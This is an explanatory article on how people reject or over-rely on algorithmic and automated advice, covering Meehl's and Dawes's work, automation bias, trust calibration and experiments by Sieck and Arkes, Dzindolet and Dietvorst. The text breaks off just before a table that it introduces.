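# Ignoring and Blindly Following Algorithmic Advice: The Early Decision-Support Experiments and What They Established About Trust

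## Decision aids and two opposite mistakes in using them

People who get advice from a formula or a machine can make two opposite mistakes, rejecting good advice or following bad advice. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, begins with real examples of both. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the potential benefit. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

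A decision aid is any formula, program or device that gives a person a prediction, warning or recommendation but leaves the final decision to them. Examples include an equation that predicts a student's grades from test scores, a cockpit alarm, and software that marks a suspicious patch on a scan. Some machines, such as autopilots, carry out the task themselves, but they raise the same questions about trust as long as a person watches them and can take over. From the 1970s to the 2010s, psychologists, accounting researchers, engineers and medical researchers ran experiments on how people use such aids. Some experiments found that people rejected aids that were more accurate than they were, while others found that people followed aids that were wrong.

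### Why rejecting a formula counts as a mistake

Rejecting advice is sensible if the advice is poor. Psychologists came to see the rejection of formulas as a puzzle because of evidence going back to Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, and his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl compared two ways of making predictions from facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert looks over the facts and forms a judgment. In the statistical method, which later writers also call mechanical, someone applies a fixed rule to the facts, such as an equation or a table, so the same facts always produce the same prediction.

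Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods on the same task. In one of them, Theodore Sarbin compared predictions of first-term grades for 162 freshmen at Minnesota. A clerk entered each student's high-school rank and aptitude-test score into an equation. The counsellors had the same rank and score, and they also had personality and interest tests, an eight-page form the student had filled in, and an interview. The equation's predictions correlated .45 with the men's grades and .70 with the women's, compared with .35 and .69 for the counsellors' predictions. (A correlation of 0 means that predictions and grades have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they have a perfect one.) Meehl did not count these differences as significant, but the counsellors had predicted no better than the equation despite their extra information.

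Meehl concluded that the formula had done about as well as the clinician or better in all but one of "16 to 20 studies" (reproduced in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) reclassified the exception as a tie because of an error in that study's statistics. In 1954 Meehl was cautious about generalizing the result. Nearly all the studies concerned success in training, return to crime or recovery from a major psychosis, and he complained that he knew too little about the clinicians' skill.

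Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a formula does not have to be very good to be useful. He tried to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate 111 graduate students, using each student's test score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college. A linear model multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds the results. When the weights were fitted to past data, the model's predictions correlated .38 with the ratings of students outside that data. When all three weights were set equal, the correlation was .48. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated .19 with the professors' later ratings, but that figure is shaky because it is based on only 23 students.

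Dawes argued that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining it into a judgment. In a study by Hillel Einhorn that Dawes describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but the coded features did when Einhorn combined them in an equation. Telling people exactly how much weight to give each feature may not be enough to improve their judgments. Goldsberry (1983), in *In Search of the Components of Task Induced Judgment Decrements*, asked 24 students to rate imaginary job applicants in their heads. Those who had the exact weights did no better than those who knew only which skills mattered most.

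*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, was the largest comparison, a meta-analysis that pooled 136 studies in health and human behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. In a 1996 summary of the same data, Grove and Meehl counted a study for one side only if the gap was at least as large as 60% correct against 50%. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly ties and 8 favoured the clinician, even though the clinicians usually had all the formula's information and more. Overall, formulas were rarely less accurate than experts, often about as accurate, and cost less.

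These comparisons pit a person against a formula, so they don't directly show how well a person does with a formula's help. Practitioners often objected that they used both methods anyway. Grove and Meehl replied that a practitioner with a file of facts about one person still has to combine them into a single prediction. In one study in Meehl's book, fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 freshmen. When they knew the formula's prediction before making their own, their predictions tended to be less accurate than the formula's, though the difference was of borderline significance. Like anyone using a decision aid, these counsellors could see the formula's better prediction, but they moved away from it. Yet the formula also helped some of them, since counsellors who predicted poorly did as well as the good ones once they could use its table.

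### Names for the two mistakes

Algorithm aversion means choosing human judgment over an algorithm, or giving it more weight, when the algorithm is known to be more accurate or could be seen to be. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term in *Algorithm Aversion* to describe people's reluctance to use superior forecasting formulas. The definition doesn't claim that people dislike algorithms in general, although the name suggests it. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) note in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* that researchers have recently disputed whether aversion is the default.

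Automation bias means relying on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, whose studies of simulated flight made the term known, described such cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias can lead people to make a commission error, in which they act on a wrong automated recommendation despite available information that contradicts it, or an omission error, in which they miss an event because the aid did not report it. The Royal Majesty's crew, who kept to a wrong course for a day without noticing, came closer to an omission error. The term is now used well beyond aviation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, applies it to over-reliance on AI systems and connects it with harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

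Engineers usually prefer a third pair of words, "misuse" and "disuse", from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or under-using it. They added "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who must work with it.

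Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which can far outnumber true ones when faults are rare. If a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of healthy checks, then 100,000 checks will produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. An operator who learns to ignore this alarm is right that most of its warnings are false, but will miss nearly every fault it catches.

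These vocabularies overlap but don't quite match. "Misuse" and "disuse" can describe a person's general policy toward a machine. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), for example, defines disuse as failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would bring the best results. Researchers on AI advice often use "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" to describe single cases: following advice that is wrong, and rejecting advice that is right. The best available policy can therefore include cases of over-reliance. Someone who would be right 70% of the time alone, and who cannot tell when a 90%-accurate aid errs, does best to follow it every time, even though one case in ten will then be an instance of over-reliance.

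### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, so too little or too much trust may not fully explain these mistakes. They define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the aid's output or leaving a task to it. Drawing on social psychology, they propose that beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow.

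Circumstances often keep people from acting on their trust in an aid. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that the effort outweighs the benefit. A tired operator may rely on a machine without trusting it much. Self-confidence also matters, because someone can think highly of an aid but even more highly of their own judgment. So experimenters cannot measure trust by recording only whether people took the advice, and they cannot tell from a questionnaire about trust what people would do.

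Lee and See use "calibration" for how well a person's trust matches the automation's actual capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them is distrust, which may lead to disuse. They distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Resolution is low if an operator's trust barely changes when a machine goes from very good to very poor. They also describe the specificity of trust, meaning whether it applies to the whole system or to particular functions, and whether it follows the machine's performance from moment to moment or only over the long run.

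Specificity deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a person whose trust is perfectly calibrated on average can still use an aid badly. Someone who knows that an aid is right nine times in ten can't tell from that alone when it is wrong. They also need information that bears on the individual case, such as independent evidence or knowledge of the conditions under which the aid fails. Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A track record is information about performance, while an explanation of how an aid reached its output is information about process and might help with an individual case where a track record cannot.

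### The arithmetic of following advice

Consider a yes/no question on which an aid gives advice. Let *a* be the aid's accuracy, *f* the share of its right advice that the person follows, and *w* the share of its wrong advice that the person follows. The person ends up right in two situations: the aid is right and the person follows it, or the aid is wrong and the person does not. Therefore

final accuracy = *a*·*f* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*).

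Now let *a* = 0.9, *f* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.5. In 1,000 cases the aid is right in 900, and the person follows it in 810 of those. It is wrong in 100, and the person catches 50. That makes 860 right answers, an accuracy of 0.86, while the aid alone would have scored 0.90. The person does worse than someone who accepts all the aid's advice, because they correct 50 of its errors but reject its right advice 90 times. With an aid this accurate, a person who catches half its errors will do worse than the aid if they reject more than about 5.6% of its right advice.

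The table keeps the aid at 0.9 and changes the user.

| User | *f* | *w* | Share of all advice accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Worked case | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Worked case, after becoming more accepting | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Accepts 86% of advice at random | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Accepts 86% of advice, rejects every error | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

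Three of these users accept the same share of the advice, but their accuracy ranges from 0.79 to 0.96 because they differ in how well they tell good advice from bad, as measured by the distance between *f* and *w*. The more accepting user is more accurate than before, at 0.89 instead of 0.86, but catches only a fifth of the aid's errors instead of half. With any aid that is right more than half the time, accepting all kinds of advice more often raises accuracy. An experimenter who found that a new feature raised both acceptance and accuracy might therefore conclude that it had helped people judge the advice, when it had only made them accept more of it.

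Dzindolet and colleagues estimated these quantities in an experiment. Participants saw about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and said whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. Before answering, they saw the verdict of a "contrast detector" that they knew to be right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The probability of error was .27 when the detector was wrong and .13 when it was right. (These figures come from a signal-detection analysis, not a raw count, so they only approximate *w* and 1 − *f*.) The researchers concluded that misuse was more likely than disuse. The rates support that, but the 90% detector gives right advice far more often than wrong advice. If the same rates held for it, rejecting right advice would account for about 117 errors in 1,000 slides, and following wrong advice for about 27. Final accuracy would be roughly 0.86,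 below the detector's own. With the 60% detector, the same rates would give about 0.81, well above the detector's own accuracy, so whether a person improves on an aid depends on the aid as well as the person.

The formula gives every error equal weight, even though a missed tumour is worse than a needless second scan. When there are more than two possible answers, someone who rejects wrong advice may pick another wrong answer, so the formula overstates accuracy. It also counts people as following the advice whenever their final answer agrees with it, though some would have given the same answer without the aid. To identify them, an experimenter has to record everyone's answers before showing the advice.

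### Several fields, one question

Psychologists of judgment in the tradition of Meehl and Dawes mostly asked whether people would accept a formula with a known record, and tried to explain why people rejected it. Accounting researchers asked similar questions about auditors and lenders, and some of their work reached the psychologists. Dawes discusses a 1976 study in which Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, slightly more often than the equations Libby had built to imitate them. But when Lewis Goldberg rescaled the financial data, most of the equations were more accurate than the officers.

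In process control, by contrast, operators ran a plant for hours, could switch each automatic controller on or off, and saw controllers fail from time to time, so it was natural for engineers to measure how trust rose and fell and how closely operators watched. Aviation researchers started from accidents and worried about crews who had stopped checking the automation. In medicine, the aid was often a program that suggested a diagnosis, and researchers measured whether the doctor's diagnosis improved.

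These differences partly explain why the fields seldom cited one another. A psychologist looking for work on "prediction" would not have found a paper on "monitoring", and a one-off choice between two forecasters does not look much like a shift in a control room. Among the exceptions was Goldsberry, who drew on the psychology of judgment while writing for the US Navy's engineering psychology programme and remarked in passing that users often mistrust machine aids whose diagnosis conflicts with their intuition. The work was scattered even within engineering, and in 2004 Lee and See wrote that nobody had yet produced an integrative review of trust and reliance on automation. Burton, Stein and Jensen later reviewed 61 articles on algorithm aversion, published between 1950 and 2018, in *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* (2020).

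The separation led researchers to overlook relevant evidence. When Dietvorst and colleagues reviewed writing on the causes of algorithm aversion, they judged most of it anecdotal and named one experiment, from 1986, as an exception. But in 1999, Mary Dzindolet and other psychologists working with the US Army had asked students whether a reward should depend on their own answers or the contrast detector's. Of the students who had just learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers.

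## Experiments that offer people a formula more accurate than they are

Later researchers reused the simple design of the 1986 experiment that Dietvorst and colleagues picked out. People judge a series of cases whose outcomes the experimenter already knows. The task is probabilistic, meaning that even the best rule based on the available facts is sometimes wrong. The experimenter gives people a rule, tells them how often it is right, and lets them follow it, ignore it or do something in between.

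Since people are given the formula, they could match its score by copying its answers. Anyone who scores lower has lost accuracy by using their own judgment, and the experimenter can count the extra wrong answers. The experimenter learns much less about motives, because someone who ignores the formula may dislike formulas, doubt the experimenter's figure for its accuracy or expect to do better.

### Baseball awards and student honours

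Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, used two tasks of this kind. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, describe the one about baseball. Participants took a quiz on the rules of baseball. Then, for each of 19 seasons, they chose which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award. They saw each player's batting average, home runs and runs batted in, and his team's place in the standings. The experimenters told them they would be right about 75% of the time, or in about 14 of the 19 seasons, if they always chose the player whose team had finished highest.

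People who did badly in the quiz used the rule more and picked significantly more winners than people who did well. The people who knew more about baseball were also more confident. It was reasonable to think their knowledge might help, since a keen fan might remember who won, but it didn't help enough to make up for ignoring the rule. The obvious explanation is that confidence kept them from using it, but people who know a lot about baseball differ from others in more than confidence, and may, for example, enjoy guessing more.

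The other task was to predict from the grades of 20 students which of them had won honours. A simple formula got 70% right, and the experimenters warned participants that it was hard to beat. In *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (1999), Camerer and Hogarth reviewed this experiment and 73 other studies of payment. Unpaid participants mostly used the formula and got 66% right, while those who earned 10 cents per trial tended to abandon it and got 63% right. In the control group, unpaid participants got 70% right, those paid by the trial got 64%, and those competing for a prize for the best of 16 people got 66%. Over 20 students, six percentage points is only about one extra mistake, but it is surprising that payment lowered accuracy at all.

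In *Education Increases Decision-rule Use*, Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2022) also varied what they told participants about the formula. They told some that formulas predict better than overall human judgment, some that judgment predicts better, and some that the two are about equal. Those who heard that formulas are better used the formula more and were more accurate, though payment still lowered their accuracy. The experimenters had simulated the data so that nothing outside the formula helped predict who won honours, which meant nobody could beat it except by luck. Every departure from the formula was therefore a mistake on average, but in real life some extra fact often matters.

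Arkes and his co-authors suggested that telling people the right answer after each case reduces their trust in the formula, because people switch strategies after a mistake. When the best available strategy is right 70% of the time, someone who tries something else after each failure will keep abandoning it.

### Auditors, analysts and pressure to perform

Accounting researchers had a practical reason to study the same problem, since auditors and analysts work for money, under review, and increasingly with formulas to help them. Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, studied the effects of such pressures. Participants used three numerical measures of each company's finances to predict which of four rating categories its bonds fell into. Some also had an aid, a score that combined the three measures. The best two of 51 participants each won a prize of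 about $120 in 1997 money.

Camerer and Hogarth report that, without the aid, the prize raised the average number of correct ratings from 4.64 to 5.58. Feedback raised it to 5.55, and having to justify the ratings in writing raised it to 5.31. With the aid, the prize lowered the average from 6.38, the highest of any group, to 6.04. The prize also reduced the variance in scores from 3.57 to 1.74 among people without the aid but increased it from 1.85 to 3.35 among people with it, as one would expect if some of those competing for money kept to the aid while others left it. Even so, people competing for the prize did better on average with the aid than without it.

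Camerer and Hogarth attribute the pattern to the kind of task. Extra effort helps people recall a list or do clerical work, but in these experiments a simple calculation from a few numbers does well, and people who try harder make the result worse by adding their own judgment.

Sieck and Arkes cite Ashton as finding that only 2 of 91 auditors used a bond-rating aid consistently. They date the study to 1991, but their reference gives the title and volume of the 1990 paper, so it is probably the same study. An auditor who followed the aid on nearly every bond might still not count as consistent. Pressure doesn't always reduce accuracy when people have an aid. In a 1992 study, Ashton found that an aid and a duty to justify one's judgments raised accuracy.

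In a 1996 study of earnings forecasts, Stacey Whitecotton had professional financial analysts rate their confidence after a couple of practice trials, before the real task began. Analysts who were more confident relied less on the decision aid. This timing improved on the baseball experiment, because the ratings could not be a result of how people later used the aid. But Whitecotton did not try to change anyone's confidence, so something else may explain both the confidence and the low reliance. For instance, analysts who are better at forecasting have some reason to be more confident and less need of help. In another 1996 paper, *The effects of experience and a decision aid*, Whitecotton found that financial analysts were more accurate overall than MBA students and undergraduates, although their forecasts were more biased. The aid still improved the analysts' forecasts by making them track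 actual earnings more closely.

In *Decision aid reliance* (2011), Gomaa and colleagues assigned 403 students to one of four levels of pressure to perform and to an aid that was right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They compared a theory in which pressure makes people more rational about the aid with one in which pressure works through arousal. The arousal theory fit the results better at every level of reliability except 90%. Reliance rose with pressure up to a peak, after which more pressure could reduce it. Each of the 20 combinations had only about 20 students, so the position of any one peak is uncertain. But a peak could help reconcile the earlier results, since a study that compares only two levels of pressure might find a rise or a fall depending on which two it uses.

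Camerer and Hogarth warned that findings of harm from payment were likely to be controversial, and they encouraged others to try to replicate them. Neumann and colleagues tested payment again with 171 people in the Netherlands, most of them students. Each person predicted the first-year grades of 20 real applicants to a psychology programme, and of another 20 a month later. They saw each applicant's school grades, admission-test score and personal statement, along with a prediction from a formula based on the grades and the test. Some could earn up to €5 for accuracy. Payment moved people slightly closer to the formula (p = .041), and it is unclear why the effect reversed. Whether paying people drives them away from formulas is therefore not settled.

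### Sieck and Arkes test overconfidence directly

The baseball and earnings studies linked confidence to ignoring the aid, but did not show whether lowering people's confidence would make them use it. Winston Sieck and Hal Arkes tried to find out. Their participants played new lawyers who had to guess whether prospective jurors favoured letting terminally ill patients end their own lives. The "jurors" were people who had answered the 1993 General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey. Participants saw each juror's age, party allegiance, drinking habits, religious attendance and opinion of premarital sex. They guessed yes or no and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that they were right.

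To make the aid, Sieck and Arkes fitted an equation to 286 of the survey's respondents. It starts with a score,

*Y* = 0.31 − 0.02*A* − 0.26*P* − 0.37*C* + 0.21*R* + 0.63*S* + 0.30*PC* − 0.27*CR*,

and converts it into the probability of a yes, *p* = *e*^*Y* / (1 + *e*^*Y*). *A* is age in years. *P* runs from 0 for a strong Democrat to 6 for a strong Republican, and *C* is 1 for drinkers and 2 for abstainers. *R* runs from 0 for people who never attend services to 8 for those who go several times a week, and *S* from 1 for people who think premarital sex is always wrong to 4 for those who see nothing wrong with it.

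For a 40-year-old drinker in the middle of the party scale who never attends services and sees nothing wrong with premarital sex, *Y* is 1.78 and *p* is about 0.86, so the equation predicts a yes. For a 70-year-old abstainer who is a strong Republican, attends services several times a week and thinks premarital sex is always wrong, *p* is about 0.14, so the equation predicts a no.

The equation predicted correctly for 77% of the people used to build it and 74% of the 184 others whom participants would judge. Using only the best single predictor, the juror's opinion of premarital sex, gave 70% accuracy, and always guessing yes would have given 60%. Participants were told the 77% figure and warned that the equation might do slightly worse on new people. They had to click a button to see its prediction for a juror, so the results show whether they looked at the advice as well as whether they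 agreed with it.

In Experiment 1, 114 psychology students judged 120 jurors for practice and then 60 more as a test. Some had access to the equation, and some were told the right answer after each practice juror. On the test, people without the equation got 61% to 62% right, or about 37 of the 60 jurors, and people with it got 65%, or about 39. Following the equation every time would have given them about 44. People with the equation therefore gained only about two of the seven extra correct answers it could have given them. They would have got about 42 right using only each juror's opinion of premarital sex.

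People with access to the equation opened it on 43% of trials if they had received no feedback and on 30% if they had, a difference that may be due to chance. Their answers matched the equation's on 80% of jurors, compared with 75% for people who never saw it, so access raised agreement only from 45 to 48 of the 60 jurors.

### How often people were right when they overruled the equation

After the test, people with access to the equation estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with it. The instructions pointed out that either the person or the equation, but not both, must be right about each such juror, so claiming 60% for oneself meant giving the equation 40%. Sieck and Arkes report the average estimate and its bias, which is the estimate minus the true figure. People without feedback estimated 61%, with a bias of 37 points, so they were right 24% of the time. Those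 with feedback estimated 49%, with a bias of 24 points, so they were right 25% of the time.

The accuracy figures lead to nearly the same answer. When a person and the equation agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the nine-point gap between the equation's 74% and the person's 65% must come entirely from the 20% of jurors on whom they disagree. If the person is right on a share *y* of these, the equation is right on 1 − *y*, and

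0.20 × (1 − 2*y*) = 0.09,

which gives *y* = 0.275. Out of 60 jurors, the person overrules the equation on 12 and is right about 3 of them. They thought that they had been right about 6 or 7.

The equation was wrong about 26% of all jurors and roughly the same share of those on whom participants disagreed with it, so their disagreement was no sign that it had made a mistake. Participants would have done about as well by choosing 12 jurors at random and reversing the equation's answer on each. Perhaps this isn't surprising, because the equation already used the only five facts participants could see.

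People's estimates of how well they did when they disagreed with the equation need careful interpretation, because they hadn't looked at the equation for most jurors and must have been partly guessing about disagreements they never saw. Their confidence in their judgments of individual jurors doesn't have this problem, and it was also too high. On average, people with access to the equation gave themselves a 76% to 77% chance of being right, about 11 or 12 points above their actual accuracy.

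### Which kind of feedback worked

Giving some people the right answers in Experiment 1 did not reduce their confidence on the test, so the experiment could not show what lower confidence would do. In Experiment 2, Sieck and Arkes tried two stronger ways to reduce confidence on 148 students and employees, who all had the equation and learned the right answers during practice. After every 40 practice jurors, some participants had to say whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. Some saw graphs comparing their average confidence with their accuracy, including separate graphs for the jurors on whom they agreed with the equation and those on whom they disagreed.

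Neither method reduced overconfidence. The graphs had no apparent effect on anything, though they seem the more direct method. The questions about disagreements did lead people to open the equation more often on the test. Sieck and Arkes suggest that the questions may have made the equation familiar by getting people to look at it often during practice.

Experiment 3 made the graphs harder to ignore. Seventy-five students judged 60 jurors without seeing the equation or the right answers. Half then saw graphs of their confidence and accuracy, and the computer would not continue until they had correctly entered both figures from memory, along with the direction and size of the correction they needed. Then everyone judged 60 more jurors with the equation available. The students who had done the exercise opened the equation on 68% of trials and got 68% right, compared with 48% and 64% for the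 others.

The table converts the test results from all three experiments into numbers of jurors out of 60.

| Experiment and group | Trials on which people opened the equation | Answers that matched the equation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no access to the equation | – | 45 | 37 |
| 1: access, no right answers in practice | 43% | 48 | 39 |
| 1: access, right answers in practice | 30% | 48 | 39 |
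| 2: right answers only | 29% | 49 | 40 |
| 2: also questions about disagreements | 39% | 50 | 40 |
| 2: also graphs | 26% | 49 | 40 |
| 2: also questions and graphs | 48% | 52 | 41 |
| 3: no exercise | 48% | 47 | 38 |
| 3: graphs and memory exercise | 68% | 52 | 41 |

Sieck and Arkes conclude that overconfidence is one reason people neglect decision aids. Their best evidence is Experiment 3, but it is somewhat indirect. Average confidence on the test was 74% whether or not people had done the exercise. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank because people used the equation more, which made them more accurate. Sieck and Arkes had expected that confidence might not fall, since people who opened the equation saw a confidence level with it, about 75% on average, and might copy that. To show that the exercise itself lowers confidence, they ran a separate check without the equation. Confidence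 was 71.1% with the exercise and 74.6% without it (p = .039 on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction only).

So the causal claim depends partly on a difference of 3.5 points among other students. People also learned their own accuracy from the exercise. A student who has just typed in a score of around 60% and then reads that an equation gets 77% has a good reason to click, even if they feel as sure as ever about each juror. I think this still supports the general idea that people neglect aids because they overrate themselves, but it makes the feeling of confidence less important than knowing one's own score.

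The exercise did not make people better at spotting the equation's mistakes. The formula for final accuracy in the previous section gives estimates of *f* and *w*, the shares of right and wrong advice that people's answers agreed with. If the equation was right on 74% of the test jurors, people who had not done the exercise agreed with about 78% of its right answers and 77% of its wrong ones. For people who had done it, both figures were about 87%. They did better only because they agreed with the equation more often, whether it was right or wrong.

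### Other reasons for ignoring the formula

Laziness seems a poor explanation for ignoring the equation. Students taking part for course credit may not have cared how well they did, but a lazy participant could have skipped the facts about each juror and copied the equation's answers. One participant in Sieck and Arkes's experiments reported using the equation more as they got tired. Experiment 2 paid everyone $10, and people in its basic condition opened the equation on 29% of trials, almost exactly as often as the unpaid students in the same condition of Experiment 1. That comparison is weak because the $10 did not depend on accuracy. The honours and bond-rating experiments are better evidence, because they tied payment to accuracy and found that doing so made people with an aid less accurate. Neumann and colleagues' result gives some support to the idea that lack of motivation matters,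 but the effect was small.

Some evidence, all of it correlational, suggests that a dislike of statistics kept people from opening the equation. In Experiment 1, people with more positive attitudes towards statistics opened it more often (a correlation of .54). In Experiment 2, the correlation was .29 among people who had not answered questions about their disagreements, and close to zero among those who had. In Experiment 3 it was not significant. Nobody tried to change these attitudes, and participants filled in the questionnaire after the task, so their use of the equation may have affected their answers.

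Professional duty is harder to assess because none of these experiments varied people's sense of it. Sieck and Arkes mention the possibility that an auditor may feel that rating bonds is the job, and that handing it to an equation would be a failure to do it. Ashton did vary whether people had to justify their ratings, which is related, but people can justify following a formula as easily as ignoring it. The students in the jury task had no profession to defend and ignored the equation anyway, so duty can't be the whole explanation. It may still add to the problem among professionals, including the doctors who rarely use the aids available to them.

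The remaining possibility is that people hope to beat a rule they know makes mistakes. Sieck and Arkes describe a version of this from Yates and colleagues. If an aid diagnoses 87% of patients correctly and a doctor 74%, the doctor can accept both figures and still wonder whether *this* patient is one the aid gets wrong. Many participants seem to have thought about the jurors in this way. One wrote of the equation, "If they did differ, however, I still went with my gut feeling." Another followed it only when they had no idea of their own.

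The honours experiment tested a similar hope by changing what people believed about formulas and judgment, and people who heard that formulas do better used the formula more. Neumann and colleagues showed people a ten-minute video that explained why formulas do better and warned that adjusting a formula's predictions makes them less accurate. People who watched it stayed closer to the formula, both straight away and a month later. Their predictions were more accurate at first, but not detectably so after a month. Because the video covered several points, the experiment doesn't show that the warning about adjustments caused these effects.

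The hope of beating the rule is hard to separate from overconfidence, since anyone who overrules an equation on one juror must think they know better, at least about that juror. The two differ in what might change people's minds. People who overrate their own judgment need to see their own mistakes, but seeing the rule's mistakes may further put off those who reject any rule that errs. The right answers in Experiment 1 showed people their own mistakes, and also the equation's whenever they had opened it, so the experiment could not separate the two effects.

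## Experiments that show people the algorithm's mistakes

Other experimenters controlled whose forecasts people saw, to separate the effect of seeing one's own mistakes from that of seeing the algorithm's. They randomly assigned participants to see the algorithm's forecasts, a person's forecasts, both or neither. Each forecast appeared next to the true outcome. Participants then chose whose future forecasts would determine their pay.

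The groups differ at the start only by chance, so a large difference in their choices must come from what they saw. The payment makes the choice a measure of reliance, because anyone who picks the worse forecaster can expect to earn less.

### Students bet on themselves against a contrast detector

In 2002, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues published three experiments that used an early version of this bet, with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Students again looked for a camouflaged soldier with a contrast detector's help. This time, they answered and rated their confidence before they saw the detector's answer, so it could not sway them. According to the researchers' report for the US Army, some students learned after 200 slides how many errors they and the detector had made. Each student then chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count on ten slides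 drawn at random, and could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every right answer. Other students had a human aid, whom the experimenters described as the previous participant.

Most students relied on their own judgment, including 81% of those who knew that the detector was far better. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had. Before starting, students predicted that the detector would make about 14 errors in 200 slides and that a human aid would make about 46. Yet they rejected the automated aid more often than the human one. Dzindolet and colleagues attributed this mismatch to a "perfect automation" schema, a mental picture of machines as nearly flawless. Someone who holds it will find a machine's error surprising and may lose more trust over it than over a person's error.

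The students' written reasons suggest other motives too. In one experiment, 23% wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Among students who learned that the aid had made about as many errors as they had, 71% wrote that choosing it would not earn them more. That would justify indifference but doesn't explain why they preferred themselves, and Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that people enjoy feeling in control. Others felt they should earn their reward by their own work. Some of the self-reliance had nothing to do with machines, since about 44% of those with a human aid gave a reason of this kind, compared with 17% of those with the detector.

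In an experiment from 2000, Dzindolet and two co-authors found that fewer students rejected the detector if they received feedback on its superior performance, either after each slide or at the end. In the best-known experiments on the subject, seeing how an algorithm performed made people less willing to use it.

### A better forecaster that still makes large errors

Dietvorst and colleagues proposed that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even if it errs less than a person. In Study 1, 361 people in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania played admissions officers for a business school. They saw eight facts about each past student, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the student's percentile in the class for success. The measure of success combined grades, classmates' respect and later career. Participants learned that a statistical model, "put together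 by thoughtful analysts", used the same facts to make its predictions.

The experimenters divided participants at random into four groups of about 90:

- The control group saw no forecasts.
- The human group made 15 forecasts and learned the true percentile after each.
- The model group saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each with the true percentile.
- The model-and-human group made 15 forecasts and saw the model's forecasts and the true percentiles as well.

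All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. The choice applied to all ten, and participants earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the student's actual percentile.

Study 2 put all 206 participants in the model-and-human group and varied the payment rule. Studies 3a and 3b, with 410 and 1,036 people recruited online, switched the task to ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Everyone outside the control group first saw or made ten practice forecasts, and then all participants bet on a single state. In Study 4, 354 people saw exactly what a stranger in Study 1 had seen, then chose between the model and that stranger.

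The model forecast better than people in every study. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the student task and 90% to 97% larger in the airline task. In the student task, though, the model was not very accurate. It missed by 22 or 23 percentiles on average, while people missed by 27 to 29. If students are spread evenly over the percentiles, someone who guessed 50 every time would miss by about 25. In Study 1, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of $10 and people's own forecasts $1.38, so choosing one's own forecasts would have cost about 40 cents. The airline model was much more accurate, missing by a little over 4 places out of 50, while people missed by more than 8.

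### How far seeing the model lowered its support

In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Seeing the human perform did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human.

The published significance tests allow a rough estimate of how large the effect was. Take the people who saw both forecasters and compare them with those who never saw the model's forecasts. Let *N* be the number of people in both groups together, *q* the share of them who saw both forecasters, *p* the share of them who chose the model, and *d* the difference between the two groups' rates of choosing it. The test statistic χ² then satisfies

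χ²/*N* = *d*² × *q*(1 − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

In Study 1, χ² was 39.94 for 271 people, 90 of whom had seen both forecasters. If *p*, the share of the 271 who chose the model, was about half, *d* is 0.41, a drop of 41 percentage points. Any other value of *p* gives a smaller drop, though only slightly smaller unless *p* is far from a half. The table shows results for the other studies, calculated the same way.

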